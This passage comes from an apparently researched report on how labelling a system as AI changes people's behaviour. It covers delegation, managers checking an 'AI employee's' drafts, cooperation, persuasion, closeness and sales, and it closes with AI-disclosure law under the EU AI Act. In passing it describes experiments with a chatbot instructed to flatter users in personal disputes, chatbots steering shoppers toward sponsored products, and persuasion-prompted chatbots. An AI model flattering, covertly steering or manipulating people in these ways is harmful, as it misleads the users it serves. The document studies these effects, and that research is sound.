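An agent's manner can also affect delegation. Ju and Aral randomly gave their agents high or low levels of five personality traits, including agreeableness and neuroticism. They found that only one of 25 combinations of human and AI personality, a neurotic person with a neurotic agent, significantly raised delegation, so the result needs replicating. The agents explicitly pushed back in fewer than 1% of messages. This compliance may encourage people to send more instructions, whether or not they know the agent is an AI.

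### Courtesy towards machines

If people treat a machine much as they would treat a colleague, learning that it is a machine may change their behavior less than expected. Both research teams draw on Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass's idea from the 1990s that people automatically apply social rules to computers. People are polite, take turns and worry about fairness, even while denying that they treat the computer as a person.

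The group chats are a poor test of this idea. People trusted supportive agents more than contrarian ones (5.57 compared with 4.87 out of 7), but most had not identified the agents as AIs and were reacting as they ordinarily would to a person. A proper test needs people who know, or at least strongly suspect, that they are talking to a machine.

In Ju and Aral's study, some people with an AI partner said afterwards that they had believed it was an AI. In the regression, about 47% of these people's messages were still social or emotional, only five percentage points less than among people who took the AI for a human. Habit may explain this, but some may have become sure only near the end, or people may just have been answering the agent, which had instructions to chat and keep them engaged.

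Ju and Aral argue that this courtesy is wasted on an AI, because it takes no offence and needs no encouragement. In human pairs, a larger share of interpersonal messages went with more ads. They report that the relationship was reversed in AI teams, with a coefficient of −4.80. That figure is again an interaction, so the coefficient for human pairs has to be added to it:

4.25 − 4.80 = −0.55

A person who sent only interpersonal messages to the AI would therefore be expected to make about half an ad fewer than a person who sent none, which is close to no relationship. The same calculation for text quality gives a difference of −0.42 points on the seven-point scale, so quality may be somewhat lower. These are also correlations, and people who chat a lot may differ in other ways from people who don't.

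Courtesy could matter more for supervision than for output. Ju and Aral note that people hesitate to overload a human colleague or leave them an unfair share of the work. If the bookkeeper believes that a person wrote the catalogue's opening page, she may accept the third draft because asking for a fourth would be rude. If she knew it was an AI, she would feel free to keep asking. The participants who took the AI for a human showed little sign of this restraint, since they left more than half of the text to it. But their partner kept offering to do the work, and the experiment did not record whether they accepted sentences they would have sent back to a machine.

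## Checking work attributed to a tool, an AI employee or a person

People often receive an AI's work as a finished document, with only a description of who or what produced it. The furniture maker could tell its bookkeeper that this week's timber orders came from "the purchasing software" or from "Alex-3, our AI buyer". Either description tells her that an AI wrote the orders, but the second also gives the AI a role in the company, which might change how carefully she checks them.

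For *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. About 31% said their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their company lists AI agents on its organisation or workflow charts. An executive at a logistics company told the researchers about an agent with a job description and performance targets "just like anyone else". The researchers then tested whether presenting AI as an employee changes how managers review its work.

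### Three descriptions of the same drafts

About a week after the survey, managers had 20 minutes to review up to five documents. Human resources managers got job descriptions and finance managers got budgets. The researchers had planted errors in every document, and managers could highlight, flag and comment on anything that looked wrong. The final sample was 813 managers, after excluding people who failed an attention check.

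Managers in the same field all saw the same drafts, but the researchers randomly assigned each manager one of three accounts of their origin. Some read that they themselves had used an AI tool to write the drafts. Others read that the drafts were written by an AI employee called ALEX-3, and the rest read that they were written by a human employee called Alex. Both employees supposedly reported to the manager.

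| | Stated identity: AI | Stated identity: human |
|---|---|---|
| **Role: a tool the manager used** | AI tool (261 managers) | |
| **Role: an employee the manager supervises** | ALEX-3 (274 managers) | Alex (278 managers) |

Comparing ALEX-3 with Alex shows the effect of disclosing that a subordinate is an AI, and comparing ALEX-3 with the tool shows the effect of the AI's role. The tool and Alex differ in both disclosure and role.

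However, the descriptions of the tool and ALEX-3 differ in more than the role. Managers had "recently started using" the tool, whereas ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. A manager might check a system less carefully after six months because it has had time to prove itself, whatever its title. The descriptions of ALEX-3 and Alex are more alike, since both had been there for six months and appeared on the department's chart.

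### How the researchers scored a review

Wiles and colleagues measured how well managers found errors using the F1 score, which combines recall (the share of the errors that a manager flagged) and precision (the share of her flags that were real errors). With recall alone, a manager who flagged every line would get a perfect score.

Suppose the bookkeeper checks a set of orders containing 20 errors. She flags 12 items, of which 8 are errors and 4 are fine:

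precision = 8 ÷ 12 = 0.67

recall = 8 ÷ 20 = 0.40

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 0.50

If she had flagged 200 items to be safe, including all 20 errors, her recall would be 1 but her precision only 0.10, and her F1 score would fall to 0.18. A perfect review scores 1. The managers averaged about 0.48, so the invented bookkeeper's original review was slightly better than a typical participant's.

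### Almost identical accuracy under all three labels

The labels made no significant difference to how well the 813 managers checked. These figures add the estimated effect of each label to the average for the tool:

| | AI tool | AI employee | Human employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| **F1 score** | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| **Share of errors caught** | 41% | 41% | 41% |
| **Asked for a further review when this could cost them** | 46% | 48% | 45% |
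| **Share of responsibility managers took themselves** | 59% | 58% | 56% |

The sample was large enough for the margin of error to rule out an average drop in F1 score of more than about 0.04 (8% of the usual score) when "AI employee" replaces "AI tool". Accuracy was almost the same under the human label as under the tool label, with a similar margin of error. The results show no sign of automation bias, which would have led managers to miss more errors in drafts labelled as an AI's.

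Some managers missed the label, which may have hidden a small effect. The share who correctly identified who had written the drafts was 76% in the tool group, 89% in the ALEX-3 group and about 74% in the Alex group. Managers tended to say that knowing the source had affected how they reviewed. Those in the tool group averaged 3.7 on a five-point scale, although their accuracy matched that of the other groups. As with the chatbot labels mentioned earlier, people's own accounts are a poor guide to how a label affects them.

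Managers were willing to hand more decisions to a person than to an AI, though they checked the person's drafts no less accurately. In the tool group, 43% said they would let an assistant like this one make at least some decisions without human intervention. The figure was 23 percentage points higher in the Alex group, but only 6 points higher in the ALEX-3 group, a difference that could be due to chance.

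### Companies that already list AI agents on their charts

Wiles and colleagues expected the word "employee" to matter mainly where people take it seriously. A manager who has never seen an AI on an organisation chart may treat ALEX-3 as a gimmick, so the researchers looked separately at managers who had said in the first survey that their company lists AI agents on its charts.

In this subgroup, managers who reviewed ALEX-3's drafts scored about 0.07 lower on F1 than the tool group's average of 0.44, a drop of 16%. They caught about 30% of the errors instead of 37%, or roughly six in 20 instead of seven. Their precision was also about 8 points lower, meaning that a larger share of what they flagged was not an error. Reluctance to flag things does not seem to explain the drop alone, since it would usually make managers miss more errors without lowering their precision.

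Managers also asked for further review more often when the work was attributed to an "AI employee" rather than a tool. Nearly everyone wanted a second review when asking for one carried no risk, so the researchers tied the request to a gain or loss of tickets. A manager who asked for another reviewer gained three tickets if she had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if she had caught more. If she did not ask, her tickets stayed the same. Under this rule, half of the managers in the subgroup who were told the work came from a tool asked for another reviewer, and the "AI employee" label raised that share by 22 percentage points.

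Wiles sees this as passing the work along. "They're just kind of kicking it down the road," she says in HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. But asking for help was usually the right decision, because the typical manager in this subgroup had caught well under half of the errors. Under the "AI employee" label, this subgroup's decisions to ask also matched their actual performance more often, by about 17 percentage points. If the bookkeeper checks badly, her employer would presumably rather she ask a colleague to look again than approve the orders. Still, the second review takes up the colleague's time, and he may check no better.

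### How much the subgroup result can bear

Wiles and colleagues do not report how many managers in the experiment belonged to the subgroup. If the share was 23%, as in the survey, the subgroup had about 187 of the 813 managers, or 60 to 65 for each label. Only 713 managers submitted reviews that the researchers could score, which would leave about 55 per label for measuring accuracy. Based on the published standard errors, the true drop in F1 could be between almost nothing and about 13 points.

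The "AI employee" label clearly affected requests for review differently in these companies than elsewhere (p < 0.01). The evidence of a difference was less certain for accuracy (p < 0.05) and weak for responsibility (p < 0.10).

The researchers assigned the labels at random, so comparing labels within the subgroup is fair. But they did not randomly assign which companies list AI agents on their charts. Companies that do are larger on average (31% have more than 10,000 staff, compared with 17% of the others), and their managers are more junior and use AI more often. Any of these differences could explain why the label mattered there. Wiles and colleagues tested whether daily AI use, company size or being in the technology industry produced the same pattern, and none did. They did not report a similar test for seniority. The experiment therefore cannot show that adding an AI agent to a company's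 chart would weaken its managers' checking.

It is unclear whether the researchers planned this comparison, which matters because searching through enough subgroups will usually turn up an effect in one of them. *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), the experiment's public registration, predates the fieldwork and lists error detection and requests for review among the main outcomes. It does not mention organisation charts or perceived responsibility, but both may be in the full analysis plan, which is not public.

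The size of the effects depends on a modelling choice too. The main regression assumes that the human label has the same effect in every company, so its baseline for the subgroup mixes managers who reviewed Alex's drafts with those who reviewed the tool's. This matters most for responsibility, where the reported effect is a shift of about 9 points away from the manager. Approximate figures, ignoring control variables, are:

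tool group in other companies: 61.8% of responsibility taken by the manager

regression's baseline for the subgroup: 61.8 − 4.9 = 56.9%

"AI employee" in the subgroup: 56.9 − 9.3 = 47.6%

But the subgroup's tool group took 51% of the responsibility on average. The shift from that baseline is 3 or 4 points instead of 9. By the same rough calculation, the drop in F1 shrinks from 7 points to about 4, and the rise in requests for review from 22 points to about 18. The direction stays the same, but the effect on responsibility looks fairly small.

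Wiles and colleagues also repeated the analysis with the human employee as the point of comparison, to check that the result was specific to AI employees. The estimates of how the label's effect differs in the subgroup were identical to three decimal places. This adds no new evidence, because changing the comparison group in this regression only rewrites the same equation, so the estimates had to match. Separate estimates for the human label do show the opposite pattern, with higher accuracy and fewer requests for review in the subgroup, but they rest on equally small groups.

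These figures come from a March 2026 draft that Wiles and colleagues marked as preliminary. According to HCAMag, the version published in July, now subtitled *Evidence on Delegation and Oversight*, again reports a 16% drop for the subgroup and little change for most managers.

Much of the publicity has left out the subgroup. *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), from BCG, the consultancy where most of the researchers work, presents an 18% drop in errors found as a result for managers in general. O’Donnell’s *AI agents are not your “coworkers”* (2026), in MIT Technology Review, does the same. (The 16% refers to the F1 score, while 18% is close to the fall in the share of errors caught.) Krass’s *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* correctly reports that the differences were generally insignificant and that the large one was in the subgroup.

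Kropp, Bedard and colleagues also say in a public summary of their research that the experiment found humanising AI can erode professional identity and trust. In the March draft, though, the evidence for this comes from correlations in the first survey. Where leaders present AI as a teammate, managers worry more about their jobs and trust their company's use of AI less, but they are also more optimistic about AI. Changing the label in the experiment had no significant effect on worries about job security or on the wish to adopt AI.

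### Whose mistake it was

To measure perceived responsibility, Wiles and colleagues asked managers to divide 100 points among themselves, their team, the company's leadership and the AI system. The researchers expected people to see a tool's output as their own work and an employee's output as someone else's. Wiles says that you blame yourself for a mistake you make in a spreadsheet, but if you start calling the spreadsheet Steve, "at some point you might be convinced that Steve made a mistake". Krass quotes a manager whose colleagues ask why Kevin, an agent at their company, made a mistake.

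An AI cannot lose its job or its bonus, so blame assigned to it has no consequences for anyone. Wiles and colleagues use the term "accountability wedge" for the gap between who seems responsible and who can be held responsible. Kropp similarly argues in Fortune (2026) that some person has to be responsible for the process and that companies can't let people mentally transfer that responsibility to the AI.

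The results for Alex complicate this explanation. Managers who reviewed the tool's drafts gave themselves 59 points, their team 21 and the AI 14. Those who reviewed Alex's drafts had no AI to blame, and gave themselves 56 and their team about 33. The AI's share mostly moved to the team, which included Alex, while the managers' own share hardly changed. The managers who reviewed Alex's drafts also checked as accurately as the tool group. So supervising someone else's work evidently doesn't by itself make managers feel much less responsible or check less carefully. If the effect in the subgroup is real, something specific to AI employees must produce it.

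Wiles and colleagues suggest that managers delegate to an AI employee as they would to a person, but don't monitor it as they would a person. Part of the reason may be that checking a subordinate's work also helps to train them. Across the whole sample, managers were about 8 percentage points more willing to coach Alex than to give feedback on the tool, but only about 3 points more willing to coach ALEX-3, a difference that could be due to chance. If managers see no point in teaching ALEX-3, they have one less reason to check its drafts closely.

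Another explanation, from HCAMag, is that managers assume their company would not have assigned them a bad AI employee. This would fit the subgroup, whose companies have approved such agents. But companies also interview and approve human employees, so the assumption doesn't explain why ALEX-3 would get less scrutiny than Alex.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) argues that pairing an employee with an AI can make the employee seem to be the main person responsible, even when this is unwarranted. In Wiles and colleagues' full sample, managers took slightly more responsibility for the tool's drafts than for Alex's (59% compared with 56%), though the difference could easily be due to chance. Giving an AI a role label such as "employee" might reduce the responsibility a manager feels without reducing the responsibility others assign to her, in which case she would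 check its work less and still be blamed for its mistakes.

Wiles recommends that every agent have a human owner who is accountable for its mistakes. The experiment did not test this remedy, and it did not vary responsibility separately from the label, so it cannot show that feeling less responsible caused the weaker checking. A new experiment could test both by telling a random half of the managers reviewing ALEX-3's drafts that their own names will appear on the final documents. If feeling less responsible weakens checking, these managers should catch more errors than the other half.

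### Stepping in for a teammate

Managers in this experiment reviewed drafts that someone else had supposedly finished. Getu, Ivanova-Stenzel and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Teammate Identity and Cooperative Behavior in Hybrid Human–Artificial Agent Teams*, instead studied people who could step in while their teammates were working. Each team member was responsible for one segment of an online task but could also see and work on the others' segments.

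In the study by Getu and colleagues, all the teammates were computer programs that behaved the same way in every condition. The researchers kept them in the role of teammate but either labelled them openly as artificial or gave them human-like cues. This complements the comparison between the tool and ALEX-3, in which managers knew they were dealing with an AI and only its role changed.

People put in about a third less effort to make up for a teammate's work when the teammate had human-like cues than when it was openly artificial. Disclosing that a teammate was artificial therefore led people to intervene more, the opposite of what automation bias would predict.

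Getu and colleagues explain the result with a model in which people get some benefit from helping besides money, and get less of it when the teammate seems human. In a simplified form, a person steps in when

money gained + non-monetary benefit of helping > cost of the effort

The researchers tested a fixed payment and a competition between teams. With a fixed payment, helping should earn nothing extra, so the first term is zero. In a competition, a better team result can earn more money. The gap between human-like and artificial teammates appeared under both schemes, so it is hard to explain by money alone and is consistent with a difference in the second term.

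Helping a machine may be more rewarding than helping a person, even though people treated humans much more generously in the games described earlier. Stepping into a colleague's segment can imply that he is not up to the job, so people may hold back to avoid offending him. They may also resent covering for a colleague who should be doing his share, but feel no such resentment towards a program. Either motive would lower the benefit of helping a human, and the model applies in both cases.

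The result does not match the reviews in which the managers corrected Alex's drafts as much as the tool's. This may be because the managers supervised Alex, so correcting his drafts was part of their job, while Getu and colleagues' participants had their own segments to look after and could leave the rest alone. A person's own role may matter as much as the AI's. The bookkeeper might readily correct orders she has to approve, but leave a colleague's half of the catalogue alone unless she knows the colleague is an AI.

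People can intervene more without supervising better. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), teams steered through a series of rings, with each member controlling different directions. People with an AI teammate used their controls more than people in all-human teams, although the AI acted about as often as a human teammate did. Their teams performed worse, and the researchers think the extra corrections disrupted coordination. The comparison replaced a human teammate with an AI, so some of the extra corrections may have been a response to how the AI steered. The kind of task also matters, since Ju and Aral found far less direct editing in live teamwork with an AI.

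### Adding work of one's own

Getu and colleagues measured the effort people spent making up for a teammate. *When AI Does the Work* (Nikolova, Milanova and Wang, 2026) examined whether people would contribute something new, and an AI label seems to make them slightly less willing to do so. The researchers asked nationally representative samples of 1,511 people in the US and 2,117 in the Netherlands to help choose a slogan for a campaign encouraging people to drink more water. Participants rated three slogans, attributed at random to either an AI system or a human professional, and could then offer one of their own.

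The AI label lowered the share of participants who offered a slogan by 3.4 percentage points. That is 13% of the average, which implies that about a quarter of participants offered one. The effect came mainly from the Dutch sample. People also found the task less meaningful when the slogans supposedly came from an AI, though the difference was very small (0.07 standard deviations). They rated the same slogans lower and had less trust in the AI's ability to write a good one.

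Low opinions of the AI's work do not readily explain why fewer people suggested a slogan, because people who think the existing slogans are poor have more reason to suggest a better one. Nikolova and colleagues interpret the result as lower voluntary effort and suggest that AI may change how much people value a human contribution. People might reasonably think that a campaign willing to use AI slogans doesn't care much about a slogan from them.

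However, the label "human professional" implies expertise, while "AI system" carries no equivalent credential, so some of the lower trust may reflect the missing credential rather than AI authorship. Comparing "an AI system" with "a member of the public", or "a professional copywriter" with "an AI system that professional copywriters use", would help separate the effects of identity and expertise.

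Nikolova and colleagues point out that Abel and Johnson (2025) found the opposite, that an AI label increased effort on a later task. In Abel and Johnson's experiment, effort meant carrying on with a reading task, while in Nikolova and colleagues' study it meant volunteering a new idea. In Getu and colleagues' experiment, the extra work made up for gaps in a teammate's segment. An AI label could plausibly make people more willing to fix work and less willing to add to it. The bookkeeper who learns that an AI wrote the catalogue might fix more of its sentences but not share her idea for the cover.

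## Accepting advice and arguments labelled as AI

The managers who reviewed drafts were asked to find errors, but people also read advice and arguments without being asked to check them. Suppose the timber supplier's AI agent emails the furniture maker's owner to recommend ash instead of oak, saying it is cheaper and just as strong. If she accepts the claim about strength without checking it, she is deferring to the agent. Disclosing that an AI wrote the email might make her more sceptical.

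*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people find a message less persuasive when it is labelled as AI-generated. Each of the 1,601 American participants read a message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, and the researchers corrected factual errors by hand. They told some participants that an expert AI model had generated the message, told others that a human policy expert had written it, and told the rest nothing about the author. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

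The messages moved opinion by 9.74 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference:

| Comparison | Difference in persuasion | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| **AI label minus human label** | −1.04 points | −2.89 to 0.80 |
| **AI label minus no label** | 0.11 points | −1.73 to 1.96 |

The AI label could therefore have removed up to 18% of the average persuasive effect compared with no label (1.73 ÷ 9.74), or up to 30% compared with a human label (2.89 ÷ 9.74). Larger reductions are unlikely. Gallegos and colleagues consider the comparison with no label more relevant to policy, since human writing would normally carry no label. But 31% of the people who saw no label already thought an AI had written the message, and about as many were unsure, so many readers would have learned little from the AI label.

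Disbelief in the labels does not explain the result. Of the people shown the AI label, 94.6% believed it, compared with 89.3% for the human label. (The 2025 preprint by Gallegos and colleagues gave 94.6% for both labels together, but the published paper corrects this to 92.0%.) Among people who believed their label, the message was 1.82 points less persuasive when labelled as AI than when labelled as human, a difference just short of statistical significance. This comparison is less reliable because people who doubted that a human wrote the message may also have found it less persuasive. If so, excluding them makes the human label look more persuasive than it was.

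Older participants were an exception. The AI label reduced persuasion among them by 3.13 points compared with the human label, although the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about half a point to almost six.

Being persuaded also differs somewhat from deferring, because an argument comes with reasons. The owner might agree about ash because she has looked at the prices herself. In the experiment, a reader would count as persuaded whether they weighed the reasons carefully or accepted every fact on trust. However, participants judged the message about equally accurate under all three labels, so the AI label doesn't seem to have made them doubt the facts.

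### Disclosing what the AI is trying to do

Both labels in the policy experiment described the source as an expert, which could have hidden a dislike of AI. Neither label disclosed that the message was meant to persuade. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a test of disclosing that intent. In July 2026, researchers had 1,500 people in the UK talk to a chatbot given a highly effective persuasion prompt. Some saw an "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner during it, while others read that the chatbot intended to persuade them.

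Disclosing the intent to persuade made the chatbot less persuasive. People may know they are talking to an AI without knowing it has instructions to change their minds. The owner might likewise learn more from "this assistant earns the supplier a higher margin on ash" than from "this assistant is an AI".

Disclosing a commercial motive doesn't always help, though. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes two shopping experiments with 2,012 people, in which AI systems steered them towards sponsored products. Labels modelled on existing e-commerce rules didn't seem to be enough for shoppers to notice the steering. A shopper who sees a "sponsored" tag learns that someone paid to promote the product, but not that the conversation itself is part of the promotion.

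An AI label weakened persuasion in some studies of health information. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes work by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments partly made up for this. In a study of 554 people by Ballot and colleagues, talking to a language model reduced belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories, and did so more when people thought they were talking to a human. However, Gallegos and colleagues cite other conversational studies that found no significant difference between labels.

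### Closeness to a partner who may not exist

A label might matter more in a personal conversation, where people care who is speaking as well as what they say. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, studied this with 492 university students in Germany. The students answered questions in writing and read a partner's answers to the same questions. Some students got small-talk questions and others got emotional ones, such as one about their most treasured memory. They thought the exchange was live, but the researchers had collected the partners' answers in advance, from real students or from a language model playing fictional students.

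Participants then rated how close they felt to their partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles with increasing overlap. When the partner was labelled "human", participants felt closer after the AI's emotional answers than after real students' emotional answers (4.48 compared with 3.85). There was no significant difference after small talk. The AI's answers contained more words about the self, emotions and other people, and participants felt closer to partners who disclosed more.

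A second comparison, which used 334 of the participants and only the emotional questions, also varied the label. The published averages imply roughly these closeness scores:

| | Stated identity: human | Stated identity: AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Actual identity: human** | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| **Actual identity: AI** | 4.5 | 3.7 |

Overall, the AI label lowered closeness from 4.17 to 3.72, about a quarter of a standard deviation. The AI's advantage over real students appeared only under the human label. But the test of whether the label affected the AI's answers more than the students' was not significant (p = 0.155), which leaves some doubt about whether the AI label removes an advantage specific to AI.

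People who thought they were writing to an AI also wrote about 8% less. Kleinert and colleagues take this as a sign of lower motivation, which may have kept closeness from developing. But during the emotional questions, closeness grew by 1.03 points under the AI label and 1.21 under the human label. This 0.18-point difference is less than half of the final gap, so most of the gap probably existed before those questions.

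Some of the loss may be reasonable. The AI's treasured memories belonged to students who did not exist, and people learn something important about such a memory from a truthful label. But whether a claim about the strength of ash is true doesn't depend on who makes it.

A photograph is evidence only if somebody took it, so labelling an image as AI-generated gives people a reason to doubt what it shows. In two experiments described in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations.

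People can feel close to someone without following their advice. Kleinert and colleagues had planned to measure trust with a game played for money, but 47.4% of participants transferred the maximum amount, leaving too little variation to analyse. The experiment therefore can't show whether the label made people more cautious.

### Sales calls and shopping chats

*Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019), a field experiment that predates today's language models, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to receive highly structured sales calls from chatbots or human workers. Chatbots that did not disclose their identity sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When chatbots disclosed their identity before the conversation, the purchase rate fell by more than 79.7%.

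The 79.7% figure is a relative reduction, so if ten in every 100 customers would have bought from the undisclosed chatbot, only about two would have bought from the disclosed one. It applies to disclosure before the conversation, and disclosing later reduced sales less. The publisher's press release, INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, says more broadly that sales fall this much if customers know about the chatbot before purchasing.

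Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt and thought it less knowledgeable and empathetic. Their calls were also shorter, so they probably bought less partly because they heard less of the pitch. Such customers are less likely to follow the recommendation, but they are not checking it more carefully. Disclosing late reduces the effect, but customers then hear the whole pitch without knowing that a machine is making it.

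A more recent field study found a much smaller effect in the same direction, on a different outcome. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) had a voice chatbot call 11,000 truck drivers about freight orders. Drivers were about 11% less likely to respond when the chatbot disclosed its identity at the start. Adding interjections and filler words made them more likely to respond and to say they would accept an order, and still improved outcomes when the chatbot disclosed its identity. As in the cooperation games, an AI's manner can partly offset the negative effect of disclosure.

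Disclosure did less harm with the drivers than with the loan customers. This might be because the drivers already used YunYou Freight, the platform that Xu and colleagues worked with, and calls about loads are part of their job, while the loan customers were getting a sales pitch. But responding to a call is also a much smaller commitment than buying a financial product.

An AI that discloses what it is can apparently sell about as well as human staff to people who choose to talk to it. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) compared an AI sales agent with human chat staff on 20 websites. The agent introduced itself as an AI shopping assistant, and 11.26% of the visitors who engaged with it bought, booked or became a sales lead, compared with 11.20% for the human staff. The company that makes the agent ran the trial and did not randomise disclosure. People who dislike AI may also have closed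 the chat when they saw the introduction, and they would then not have counted as engaged.

### Research summaries with known and unknown authors

Readers often suspect that an AI helped write a text but don't know how much it did. In *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026), 69 people trained in machine learning or related subjects rated three versions of research abstracts: the human original, the original edited by a language model, and one written entirely by the model. About half of the readers were told which version they had, and the rest had to guess.

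The guesses were right 35 times out of 98, or 36%, barely better than the 33% expected by chance. Average trust, on a scale from −2 to 2, was as follows:

| Actual author | Readers had to guess | Readers were told | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human** | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| **Human, edited by AI** | 0.28 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| **AI** | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.03 |

Akpinar and colleagues' table does not support their conclusion that disclosure increased trust even in abstracts that an AI wrote entirely. Average trust in those abstracts was almost identical whether or not readers knew the author, although it was significantly above zero only when they did. Knowing the author seems to have increased trust mainly when a human had written at least the first draft, and even those larger differences are uncertain because there were so few readers.

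The labels also affected which version people preferred. Readers eventually saw all three abstracts of a paper side by side and picked one. When they knew who wrote each one, 55% picked the edited version, but when they didn't, no version was significantly more popular. They may have liked the idea of combining a human's knowledge with an AI's polish more than the actual text. Many of these readers favoured disclosure in research, so they may have rewarded honesty about AI more than the general public would.

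Akpinar and colleagues also noticed that readers who did not know the author looked for clues such as robotic phrasing, while readers who did know complained more often about missing numbers and unsupported conclusions. Disclosure could therefore improve checking by letting people concentrate on the content. But the researchers had asked the first group to guess the author, which probably prompted them to look for clues, and the owner reading about ash would have no such instruction.

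### What people say about trust and what they do

Researchers often measure trust by asking people whether they find an AI credible or would rely on it. People's answers can differ from their behavior, because a question about AI prompts them to think about AI in general, while someone deciding about timber or a family quarrel may be thinking mostly about that decision.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* studied the flattering chatbot mentioned earlier. Researchers recruited 2,800 people and asked those who had been in a personal dispute to discuss it with the chatbot, which was instructed to treat their actions as justified. Above the chat, people saw no banner, a banner saying that the chatbot was AI, a warning that it was sycophantic, or that warning with an explanation of the harm flattery can do. The labels did not change the chatbot's influence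 on people's belief that they were in the right or on their willingness to repair the relationship.

People can think less of an adviser and still be convinced by the advice. However, this study measured only what people said they believed and intended, not whether they later apologised.

*Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment that measured behaviour. Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues had 22 people talk to two chatbots that followed the same script, one introduced as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant called Sam. People wrote more to Sam but did not rate him significantly more trustworthy. Most suspected that both were chatbots, so the introduction seems to have changed their behaviour without fully convincing them. With only 22 participants, the study could easily have missed a real difference in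 trust.

Studies that measure stated intentions can also understate AI's influence. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments with 53,977 people. AI and human communicators did not differ in their effect on attitudes or behaviour, but AI had less effect on what people said they intended to do.

### When a label might reduce deference

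These experiments suggest that a label reduces deference mainly when people care about the source for its own sake, as they do in a personal relationship, but this is an inference from separate studies. Kleinert and colleagues tested the label after emotional questions, but everyone who got small talk had a partner labelled as human, so their experiment cannot show whether the label matters more in emotional conversations than in casual ones. A direct test would vary the label in both kinds of conversation.

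High stakes might also make people more reluctant to rely on an AI. Changing one's opinion about college athletes costs no money, whereas a loan can be expensive. In *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, Choi and colleagues (2026) report a field experiment with 152,634 users of an Asian car-buying platform where the average vehicle cost about $62,000. They varied whether summaries of customer reviews carried an AI label, a human label or no label. Because every user was shopping for a car, even a large label effect would not show that the high price caused it. The role of stakes remains an inference until an experiment varies both the label and the stakes.

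People may rely less on the label when they can judge the content for themselves, but researchers have only partly tested this. Ji and Zhang's finding that strong arguments partly offset the label fits the idea. Gallegos and colleagues, however, found that prior knowledge of a policy made no significant difference to the label's effect, though they had deliberately chosen policies that people rarely discuss. The owner knows wood well, so she may hardly care who wrote the advice about ash, but she might give the label more weight if the same email made a claim about import duties.

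Deferring less to AI is useful only if people become more sceptical of false claims. According to The Debrief, researchers found that disclosing AI involvement made correct information seem less credible and misinformation seem more credible. A label with that effect would lead people to check or reject good advice and accept more bad advice.

Knowledge of an AI's record should matter too, as it did when people chose between partners in the investment game. But *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) notes that earlier research on AI persuasion had not systematically varied how accurate people believed the AI was or how accurate they observed it to be. Most participants were encountering the AI for the first time, whereas the owner may have received fifty emails from the supplier's agent and know how often it was wrong.

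## Laws that require an AI to identify itself

Businesses that operate an AI often have a financial reason not to tell people they are dealing with one, so several governments have made disclosure compulsory. Their laws differ most in what triggers the duty to disclose.

Laws differ on when an operator must disclose that it is using an AI. Some prohibit only hiding the AI in order to mislead someone, so the operator can otherwise use it without mentioning it. Others require disclosure only when a person asks whether they are talking to an AI. The rest require the operator to notify people whether or not they ask, usually with an exception for AIs that nobody would mistake for a human.

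### The European duty to inform

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, according to the consolidated text reproduced in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*. The duty does not apply if this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", or to certain systems that the law authorises for investigating crime.

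A provider is a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets or uses it under its own name. The Act calls an operator a "deployer". If the furniture maker buys its purchasing agent from a software company, Article 50(1) binds the software company. If the furniture maker develops the agent in-house, it is both provider and deployer, so the duty falls on it.

The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the EU rushed to postpone other parts of the Act before that date, through amendments in force from 27 July. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* describes only one grace period within Article 50. Providers of existing systems had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to the content those systems generate, but got no extra time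 to tell people they were talking to an AI.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) are not binding, but they cover agents in some detail. An agent that manages correspondence or negotiates contracts should disclose that it is an AI and whom it acts for. The furniture maker's agent, which signs its emails with the company's name, discloses only whom it acts for. The Commission suggests a label at the top of an email and a spoken statement at the start of a phone call. A clause in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is a distinctive tone or a vague word such as "assistant".

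No notice is necessary if a person properly reviews the AI's draft and sends it as the clerk's main contact. The furniture maker's owner could therefore avoid the notice by reviewing and sending every email herself, but not merely by being able to step in.

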